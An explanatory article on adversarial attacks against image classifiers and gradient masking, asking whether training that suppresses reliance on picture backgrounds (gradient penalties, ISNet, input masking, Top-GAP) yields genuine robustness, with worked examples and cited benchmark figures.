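# Does background-suppressing training make image classifiers robust, or does it only mask their gradients?

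## Adversarial attacks and masked gradients

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that turns a picture's pixel values into one score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list ("cat", "frog", "truck"). The class with the highest logit is the answer. Such networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but a change too slight for a person to notice can flip the answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*, and a procedure for finding one is called an *attack*.

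The best-known remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples. Some other training methods make a classifier depend less on the background of a picture and more on the object in it, and a few of the resulting networks also resist attack better, without any training on adversarial examples. That may be a real gain in robustness or an artefact of the way attacks work. Most attacks use the network's gradients, so training that happens to make the gradients less useful will make those attacks fail while the network stays as vulnerable as before.

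### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

"Slight" needs a precise definition, because an attacker who can repaint a cat as a dog will always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual one. Given a picture x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, another picture x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. ε is called the *perturbation budget*. The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attack can therefore change every pixel value, and usually does, but none by more than ε. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a common budget for small photographs is 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest.

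Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of what real attackers do. They defend it by arguing that a network that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although success under the budget doesn't guarantee robustness beyond it.

The rules must also specify what the attacker knows. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute anything from it, including gradients. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can't see the network's inner workings. Black-box access varies in how many queries the attacker can make, whether they receive the probabilities or only the winning class, and whether they have some of the training data. One black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. Another is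 to send in many altered pictures and keep the alterations that help, as the gradient-free Square attack does. A white-box attacker can use all of these methods too, so a network that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but withstanding black-box attackers doesn't guarantee that it withstands white-box ones.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training lowers a *loss*, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse on picture x with true class y. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

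The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that, to a first approximation, raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

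Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m. If each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which the gradient provides, the score shifts by ε·m·n. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 96 times the average weight, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel out.

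A single step assumes that the slope at x holds good all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many smaller steps, with a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which under ℓ∞ clips any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that, on the networks they studied, no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points of much higher loss could exist.

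The same authors wrote *adversarial training* as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change δ to each training picture. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered pictures. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists 47% accuracy for the resulting network at a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper's attacks could not push accuracy below the original claim.

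Progress since then has been steady. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed for the 8/255 budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their accuracy averaged 53.4% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the leaderboard's standard tool, and the best network reached 75.28%. On ordinary pictures, however, the 98 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. These results took years of work aimed at robustness, which is one reason to look closely at robustness that arises as a by-product.

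### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack. Ideally, a picture would count only if no permitted change caused an error. Nobody can try every change, because with changes limited to 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, and the number of combinations has more than 3,000 digits. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still gets right.

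If an attack leaves 6,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a different attack then causes 500 of those 6,000 to be misclassified, the upper bound drops to 55%. No further attack can raise it. An attack's failure on a given picture is evidence only that this search found nothing, not that the picture is safe. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful method is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no method succeeds.

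Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the difference between its loss under the worst permitted change to the image and its loss under the change the attack finds. A network can therefore score well either because it has few adversarial examples or because they are hard to find, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Their stronger attack, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10%. It reduced the accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, from 75% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to 47%.

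### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* is the most common source of that kind of gap. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for defences that build a model without "useful gradients". Adversarial examples still exist for such a model, but its gradients do not help to find them.

Their own example was defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training images. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a distilled network. They then trained a substitute network on the distilled network's outputs and ran FGSM on the substitute. The resulting adversarial examples also fooled the distilled network, so it was still vulnerable.

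Masked gradients need not be small. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks adversarially trained with only a one-step attack. Such training can lower its loss by making the network robust, or by making the loss surface curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step fails to find a strong perturbation. They found the latter in a large ImageNet network, Inception v3. Its gradients were on average larger than those of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker. Perturbations computed from the network's own gradients gave an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations computed from an undefended network gave 36.3%, so an attacker did better without access to the network than with it. The masking arose unintentionally in an ordinary differentiable network because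 it lowered the training loss.

The robustness of more elaborate methods can also be overestimated. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that this occasionally happens with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and attributes it to the method's similarity to logit pairing, which researchers had already abandoned because of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues reserve a narrower term, *obfuscated gradients*, for masking that follows from the way someone built a defence. They distinguish three kinds:

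- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect. The defence contains an operation with no derivative, or one that is numerically unstable, or for some other reason its gradient misleads.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time. The defence alters the network or the picture at random on every run, and a gradient from a single run is a poor estimate of the real one.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, typically a defence that runs a network over and over on its own output, until the gradient has shrunk to nothing or grown beyond use.

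Nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks against those seven and broke six completely and one partly.

Their definition of shattering includes defences that shatter gradients unintentionally, using only differentiable operations, if following the gradient fails to raise the loss overall. Inspecting the network's code for rounding steps or random draws therefore cannot rule out shattering. The definition also makes it harder to separate obfuscation by design from masking learned in training, so "gradient masking" is the safer term for a training method whose inventors never meant it as a defence.

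### A staircase in one dimension

A one-pixel image shows how this works. Let the pixel's value be x = 0.495, the budget be 8/255, and the loss be x − 0.515, with the classifier wrong whenever the loss is above zero. The loss starts at −0.020, so the classifier is right. The slope of the loss is 1 everywhere, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full budget to 0.526, where the loss is +0.011 and the classifier is wrong.

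Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, rounds the pixel before it reaches the classifier. The rounding uses the staircase function h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, which rounds x up to the nearest multiple of 1/c. With c = 100, the loss becomes h(x) − 0.515.

| Pixel value x | Smooth loss | Staircase loss | Slope of the staircase | Answer with the staircase |
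|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | −0.020 | −0.015 | 0 | right |
| 0.505 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0 | right |
| 0.512 | −0.003 | +0.005 | 0 | wrong |
| 0.526 | +0.011 | +0.015 | 0 | wrong |

The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a calculation will almost never land exactly on a jump. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original pixel. PGD's 20 steps also leave it unchanged. Neither attack finds an error, so the classifier looks robust, yet every value between 0.51 and 0.526 is within the budget and gives a wrong answer. Rounding has made the classifier slightly less robust, since the smooth version was correct up to 0.515.

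An attacker who ignored the slope and tried a few random values would quickly find the error, because the classifier is wrong on about a quarter of the permitted range. With 3,072 values instead of one, random guessing is impractical, so a gradient-free attack needs a clever way to choose what to try.

The trick also works without actual jumps. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function continuous. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of hitting a nonzero slope arbitrarily small. With 255 levels, inserting the function does the model no harm beyond reducing precision to 8 bits, so accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal it. A ripple can also mask the gradient. When 0.004·sin(1000x) is added to the smooth loss above, the result is differentiable everywhere and the error at 0.526 remains, but the slope has the wrong sign at roughly two points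 in five, and small steps uphill end on the nearest crest.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, is a real example of a step function. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors attacked it with a method adapted to the discrete values and found 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%, no better than an undefended network. Engineers also routinely use rounding to compress networks for small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of the same false sense of security there, because the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, yet adversarial examples made on an uncompressed copy of the network still fool the compressed one.

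### Two meanings of "shattered gradients"

The term "shattered gradients" also has an older, different meaning. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) asked why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. They compared gradients at different inputs. In a plain network, the correlation between these gradients halves with every layer, so at 24 layers it is about one in 17 million and the gradients look like white noise. With skip connections, suitable rescaling and batch normalisation (which evens out the size of a layer's signals), the correlation falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

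These gradients are correct, but they change erratically from one input to the next, which makes it harder to adjust the weights during training. The analysis concerns networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen as training goes on. Researchers who deny that a network owes its robustness to "shattered gradients" use the phrase as Athalye and colleagues do. They deny that an attacker who follows the trained network's gradients with respect to the pixels would miss misclassified images that exist within the perturbation budget.

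## How training can suppress the background

Ordinary training lowers the loss using any feature that helps predict the label. If boats nearly always appear on water, a network can do well on boats by recognising waves. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built an extreme case from the MNIST digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of every training picture and set its shade according to the digit. A small network trained on these pictures reached 99.6% accuracy on them, but only 55% on test pictures whose squares had random shades. The same kind of network reached 96% test accuracy on plain digits.

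Background-suppressing training reduces the influence of pixels outside the object on the classifier's output. Researchers have penalised the network's gradients at background pixels, penalised the background in heatmaps that explain the output, erased the background from the picture, and limited how many positions in the network's last layer can contribute to a score. Some of these methods change only the weights, while others leave an extra operation in the network that an attacker's gradient has to pass through.

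### Penalising gradients outside a mask

The gradient with respect to the pixels, which attacks follow, also indicates which pixels the output currently depends on. Ross and colleagues therefore put that gradient into the training loss. Each training picture comes with a mask A, in which Aᵢ is 1 for every pixel value that should not matter and 0 for the rest. For one picture x with true class y, the loss is:

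L = −log p(y) + λ₁ · Σᵢ ( Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ )² + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, which the network gets by applying softmax to its logits to turn them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is small when the true class has a probability near 1. The last term is a routine penalty on large weights. The middle term is new, and is the sum of the squared gradients at each masked pixel value.

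In most experiments λ₁ was 1,000, which gave the first two terms similar sizes. At that setting, one masked pixel value with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the loss, about as much as an image whose true class is assigned a probability of 0.67. A gradient one tenth as large adds one hundredth as much.

They decided against raising the gradients on the object instead, because even relevant pixels have small gradients when a picture is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the masked pixels, because human annotators make mistakes and a penalty still lets the network use a pixel that turns out to matter.

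A toy experiment shows that the penalty can change what a network learns. The pictures were 5 by 5 pixels, and two rules separated the classes equally well, one about the four corners and one about the top row. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. With masks that applied the penalty to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 pictures with masks, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. The penalty also overcame the grey squares on the digits.

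At test time, the network has the same layers as before, receives the whole picture and needs no mask. Training, however, is slower and uses more memory, because reducing a gradient means differentiating it again. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured both effects on 224-by-224-pixel pictures. The gradient penalty slowed a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) from 38.5 training steps per second to 12.5. It slowed the larger VGG-16 from 12.1 steps per second to 2.6 and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Their own method penalises activations, the outputs of intermediate layers, wherever the mask marks an unwanted signal. It needs no second derivative and ran at nearly full speed.

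*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) uses no human-made masks. At each training step, the method computes a gradient, smooths it, treats the regions where it is strongest as foreground, and penalises how much it varies elsewhere. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points, and training took about 2.4 times as long. The weakness is that the network's own gradient defines the background, so if the network already depends heavily on a background feature such as waves, that feature may count as foreground.

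### Penalising relevance in heatmaps

Ross and colleagues used networks with only two hidden layers, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) replaced the gradient with a heatmap from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) and named the resulting classifier ISNet.

An LRP heatmap gives each pixel a number, its relevance, for how much it raised or lowered one chosen logit. The calculation starts at the logit, whose value is the total relevance, and works back through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit k computes zₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖaⱼ from inputs aⱼ with weights wⱼₖ, then input j receives:

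Rⱼ = Σₖ [ wⱼₖaⱼ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) ] · Rₖ

The ε in this formula is a small stabilising constant, 0.01 in ISNet, and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, so z = 4, and the unit's relevance is also 4. The inputs then receive relevances of almost exactly 6 and −2. The minus sign marks the second input as evidence against the class. Repeating this division down to the pixels produces the heatmap. The first layer uses a slightly different rule because pixel values have a fixed range.

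In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, an LRP heatmap with ε set to zero equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. A positive ε reduces the contribution of weakly active units. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, use this relation to compute the heatmaps. Their program calculates the gradient as usual, but multiplies it by a/(a + ε) at each ReLU unit with output a. With ε = 0.01, a unit with output 1 passes on 99% of the gradient and a unit with output 0.01 passes on half. ISNet's penalty therefore acts on a denoised version of the gradient.

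The ISNet loss is a weighted sum of the classification loss and a heatmap loss. The masks here are 1 on the object and 0 on the background. For each heatmap, the training program takes absolute values, divides them by the average relevance on the object, discards everything on the object and pools the rest into a number r between the background's average and its maximum. At the usual setting, the penalty is ln(1 + r). Background relevance equal to the object's average gives a penalty of 0.69, and a tenth of that relevance gives about 0.10. Because of the division, shrinking all relevance by the same factor does not reduce this penalty. A further term keeps the total relevance on the object within a preset range.

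Each training image needs one heatmap per class, because a heatmap for only the predicted class would miss a background that determines the prediction by lowering the other classes' logits.

Bassi and colleagues tested ISNet on photographs of three dog breeds, each paired with a background shape: a triangle, square or circle. A standard classifier got 192 of 201 test pictures right when the shapes matched the breeds, 89 when there were no shapes and 10 when the shapes pointed to the wrong breed. ISNet's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed at about 0.55 in all three tests. A standard classifier trained on photographs without shapes scored about the same. A classifier trained with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored 0.85 with matching shapes and 0.30 with misleading ones.

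A similar gap appeared on chest X-rays, where the misleading background cues occurred naturally. Researchers often assemble COVID-19 collections by taking each diagnosis from different hospitals, so a classifier can infer the diagnosis from marks and other details outside the lungs. On X-rays from hospitals absent from the training data, ISNet scored 0.773, compared with 0.546 for a standard classifier and 0.550 for the gradient penalty. These comparisons come from ISNet's inventors, but Zhang and colleagues also found that signals suppressed by a gradient penalty could reappear in the deeper layers of a large network.

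One heatmap per class becomes expensive when there are many classes. For 120 dog breeds, the original ISNet would have needed about two months of training. The *Faster ISNet* variants took about a day, because they use only one or two heatmaps per picture:

- Dual ISNet starts from all the logits at once. Positive relevance from one logit can cancel negative relevance from another, so it adds a second heatmap that carries only positive contributions.
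- Selective ISNet explains a single quantity that depends on every logit, the log-odds of the class with the lowest score.
- Stochastic ISNet draws one class at random for each picture. It picks the winning class half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest.

At test time, every version is an ordinary classifier that needs no masks or heatmaps. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) applies such a penalty to medical images, using Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heatmap calculated from a network's later layers. It penalises the share of the evidence for a disease that lies outside its annotated boxes. It does not require the evidence to fill the boxes, since that would teach the network to use the healthy tissue inside them.

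### Erasing the background

A more direct method is to remove the background before the network receives the picture. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, apply a simple function to every picture:

F(x)ᵢ = xᵢ if pixel i belongs to the object, and 0 otherwise

One method trains VGG-19 classifiers on masked pictures and also masks the pictures at test time, leaving the loss unchanged. The idea came from MNIST, where setting every pixel to pure black or pure white makes a classifier much harder to attack, although doing the same to colour photographs helps little. The method is based on the suspicion that this helps on MNIST mainly by clearing the background.

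The test used two sets of small pictures with masks. The masks kept about 25% of the pixels in pictures of German road signs and about 56% in pictures of objects, such as chairs and boats, cut out of the MS-COCO photograph collection. On unattacked pictures, masking left accuracy unchanged at 98.04% for the signs and raised it from 79.46% to 81.64% for the objects.

With a fixed mask, a background pixel's gradient is exactly zero, and no change to the pixel, however large, can alter the output. But the mask must also be available at test time. Vaishnavi and colleagues assumed correct masks and allowed the attacker to change only the object's pixels, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what masking could achieve. A working system would need a second network to find the object, and an attacker could try to fool that network too. The mask's outline also reveals the object's shape,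 which the classifier may come to rely on.

A network trained on images with the background removed does not learn to ignore backgrounds, because its training images contain none. In the X-ray experiments, Bassi and colleagues also trained a classifier on images from which a separate network had removed everything but the lungs. The classifier scored 0.645 on images processed this way and 0.217 on whole X-rays.

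### Top-GAP: limiting how many positions count

*Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) suppresses the background without masks by changing how the network turns its final layer into logits and adding a penalty that pushes most of that layer towards zero.

The last layers of a typical convolutional network produce a grid of positions, each holding many values. EfficientNet-B0, for example, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 1,280 values each. *Global average pooling*, or GAP, averages each of those values over all 49 positions, giving the corners the same weight as the centre. A linear layer then computes the logits from the averages.

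Top-GAP first replaces the coarse 7-by-7 grid with a finer one, because each position in the coarse grid covers too much of the picture. A convolutional network produces grids at several resolutions on the way to its last layer, for example 28 by 28, then 14 by 14, then 7 by 7. A simplified *feature pyramid* takes the last three or four grids, passes them through small convolutions, enlarges them to the size of the largest and adds them. For ResNet-18, the result is a 56-by-56 grid, or 3,136 positions.

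A 1×1 convolution then computes the same set of weighted sums at every position, one sum per class. This produces a map for each class, with high values where the network detects evidence for that class. The map can also serve as a heatmap. Although the order would make no difference with ordinary GAP, Top-GAP has to apply the weighting before the averaging because it then selects positions separately for each class.

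The logit for a class is the mean of the k highest values in its map. This is max pooling when k = 1 and GAP when k equals the number of positions. Nieradzik and colleagues tried values of k from 64 to 2,048, or about 2% to 65% of the positions in a 56-by-56 map, and reported the value that gave the best result on each measure.

Finally, the loss has an extra term:

L = λ‖X‖₁ + cross-entropy

X is the set of all class maps, and its ℓ1 norm, ‖X‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. The term pulls every value towards zero, while the cross-entropy keeps up the values that help classify the picture. Nieradzik and colleagues found λ = 1 sufficient for most datasets. Their code presumably averages the norm over the maps. With a plain sum, raising one selected value by 1 would add 1 to the penalty but lower the cross-entropy by less than 1/k, so the best solution would be a map of zeros, whereas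 the trained networks classify well.

A map of 4 by 4 positions for the true class, with k = 3, shows how the parts interact:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.4 | **5.0** | **4.0** | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.3 | **3.0** | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Row 4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The three highest values are 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, so the logit is 4.0. GAP would average all 16 values and get 1.0. Under GAP, the gradient of the logit is 1/16 at every position. Under Top-GAP, it is 1/3 at the three selected positions and zero at the other 13, including the position with 2.0, which may well lie on the object. Changing that 2.0 doesn't affect the logit until it passes 3.0, when it replaces the third-highest value and starts to receive gradient.

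Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.7. The gradient of the cross-entropy at each of the three selected positions is (0.7 − 1)/3 = −0.1, so a training step raises those values. If the ℓ1 term is an average over the 16 positions, its gradient is 1/16, or about 0.06, at every positive value, which lowers that value. The selected values still grow until the probability reaches about 0.81, because 0.1 is more than 0.06. Only the ℓ1 term affects the values at the other positions, so they shrink towards zero.

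Nieradzik (2025), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Microscopic Wood Identification*, tested combinations of the top-k mean, the pyramid and the ℓ1 term in an EfficientNet-B0 trained on single-object COCO pictures. The unmodified network was 80.1% accurate. Adding only the top-k mean lowered accuracy to 68.1%, and adding the top-k mean and the pyramid without the ℓ1 term lowered it to 53.2%. With all three, accuracy was 80.3%. Leaving out just the pyramid or just the top-k mean lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although the thesis calls each component crucial. The only requirement for preserving accuracy is that the top-k mean not be used without the ℓ1 term.

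The ℓ1 term also seems to account for most of the background suppression. Nieradzik and colleagues measured how strongly a corner of the map responds to the pixels in ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs. The response was close to zero both with the full method (0.005) and with a full-strength ℓ1 term but no top-k mean (0.002). However, accuracy was 69% with the full method and 63% with the ℓ1 term alone. Selecting the top k seems to prevent a strong ℓ1 penalty from reducing accuracy.

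The network still gets no information about which part of the picture is the object. If waves are the best evidence for a boat, the k highest values can all lie on the waves. The choice of k reflects only the object's expected size, and Nieradzik and colleagues acknowledge that a single k suits microscope images, where objects vary little in size, better than ordinary scenes. Each position in the map also draws on a wide area of the picture, so background pixels near the object can still influence a selected position.

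A test with swapped backgrounds suggests that the method modestly reduces reliance on the background. Nieradzik and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs and tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset that places the birds in front of new backgrounds. The method raised accuracy from 46.8% to 52.0% for ResNet-18, from 52.1% to 56.4% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 72.2% to 73.7% for the more modern ConvNeXt-tiny.

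### What remains at test time

The gradient penalty and ISNet shape the weights using the training pictures, but nothing enforces their penalties on a new picture. Top-GAP's limit applies to every picture because the pyramid and the top-k mean stay in the network, so an attacker who uses gradients has to compute them through the top-k selection. Input masking makes the attacker's gradient zero at the background pixels as long as the mask stays fixed.

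| Procedure | Masks in training | Masks at test time | Acts on | Network at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Yes | No | Gradients at the pixels | Unchanged |
| ISNet | Yes | No | Heatmaps closely related to gradients | Unchanged |
| Input masking | Yes | Yes | Pixels | Same classifier behind a masking step |
| Top-GAP | No | No | Activations in the class maps | Pyramid, class maps and top-k mean added |

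## How ignoring the background could give real robustness

Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker may change every pixel in a picture, including those of the sky behind a bird. Each change to the sky adds a little to the attack, but only if the network's output depends on the sky. Background suppression could therefore make a network harder to fool without masking its gradients. It would help most in networks where changes to the background had contributed most of an attack's effect.

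### The object's share and the background's share

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values i. The FGSM step, which sets each δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ, makes this sum as large as the budget allows:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Every pixel value contributes its own term to the ℓ1 norm, so the total divides exactly into two parts:

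ε‖g‖₁ = ε‖g_object‖₁ + ε‖g_background‖₁

Suppose the background contributes 75% of the total, and training reduces that contribution to zero without changing the object's. The total falls to a quarter of its original value so, to first order, an attack at 8/255 on the new network raises the loss as much as an attack at 2/255 did on the old one.

This calculation uses only the slope at the original picture. The total rise in the loss is the slope added up along the whole path from x to x + δ, so guaranteeing a limit on the rise requires the largest ‖g‖₁ anywhere within the budget. The gradient can be small at x but large a short distance away. A fixed mask rules that out for the background, but a gradient penalty does not. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) concede in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* that such penalties constrain a network only very near its training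 examples.

### What a smaller effective budget is worth

Ordinary networks are so fragile that even a fourfold reduction does little at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack on two kinds of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
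|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.67% | 74.39% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | 68.33% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 62.14% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 49.59% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 28.40% |

If the first-order estimate held, the example network's robust accuracy would rise from 0% to about 6%. To match the 28.40% of adversarial training, its remaining gradient would have to be equivalent to a budget between 1/255 and 2/255, which would require the background to account for between 75% and 87.5% of the original total gradient.

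The same cut would help more against a weaker attack, raising accuracy from almost zero to about 39% at a real budget of 4/255. Small budgets matter because people fail to notice the changes. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey of 330 people, respondents nearly always missed the smallest changes but recognised those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

The estimate also optimistically assumes that the object's part of the gradient stays the same. Without the background, the network has to reach the same confidence using fewer pixels, so it may respond more strongly to each of them. If the object's part doubled, an attack at 8/255 would act like one at 4/255, where the ordinary network gets 0.04% of images right, and if it quadrupled, there would be no benefit left.

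### Fragile and sturdy background cues

Backgrounds also supply evidence for the right answer, and a network that ignores them gives that up. A linear classifier shows the trade-off exactly, because its slope is the same everywhere. Let the *margin* m be the true class's score minus the runner-up's, and let w be the weights that produce this difference. An attack can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the answer survives as long as ε is below m/‖w‖₁. The margin and the weights both divide into an object part and a background part. With invented numbers:

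| The classifier uses | Margin | Sum of absolute weights | Budget it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object alone | 2 | 50 | 0.040 (about 10/255) |
| The object and a fragile background cue | 2 + 1 | 50 + 150 | 0.015 (about 4/255) |
| The object and a sturdy background cue | 2 + 6 | 50 + 100 | 0.053 (about 14/255) |

Removing the background improves robustness if the background contributes less margin per unit of weight than the object does. A faint texture in the grass is likely to be a fragile cue because its pixel values barely differ between classes. The classifier needs large weights to pick up the difference, and an attacker can exploit those weights. A broad expanse of blue is a more robust cue because small weights are enough to detect it and a change of 8/255 hardly affects it.

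Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found a similar condition in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They studied a linear model that predicts a number from *core* features, which determine that number, and *spurious* features, which only correlate with it. They derived a formula for the model's average loss under the worst attack and minimised it for a case with two core and three spurious features. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker made the model rely on the spurious features only when these had a larger scale than the core ones, while training against an ℓ2 attacker made it rely on them regardless of scale.

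An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker must spread it more thinly when the model uses more features. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker can alter the background without reducing the changes to the object. Ignoring the background is therefore more likely to help under ℓ∞, the norm used for most of the reported robustness figures for background suppression.

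Moayeri and colleagues also deliberately created a sturdy cue. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red if they belonged to one of five classes and slightly green if they belonged to the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate a ResNet-18 was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. The tint covered the object as well as the background, but a sturdy cue confined to the background should work the same way, so a network that learned to ignore it would become easier to attack.

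### Masks on road signs and everyday objects

The masked classifiers of Vaishnavi and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the calculation, because their background gradient is exactly zero. Their attack was PGD with ten steps at 8/255. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Training | Road signs, whole pictures | Road signs, masked | Objects, whole pictures | Objects, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
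| Ordinary | 18.69% | 38.38% | 2.28% | 3.01% |
| Adversarial | 55.25% | 64.57% | 30.80% | 53.62% |

If every pixel had a similar gradient, keeping 25% of the pixels would reduce the effective budget for the signs from 8/255 to 2/255, and keeping 56% would reduce the budget for the objects to about 4.5/255. The results after ordinary training fit that pattern, with a gain of 20 percentage points for the signs and less than one for the objects.

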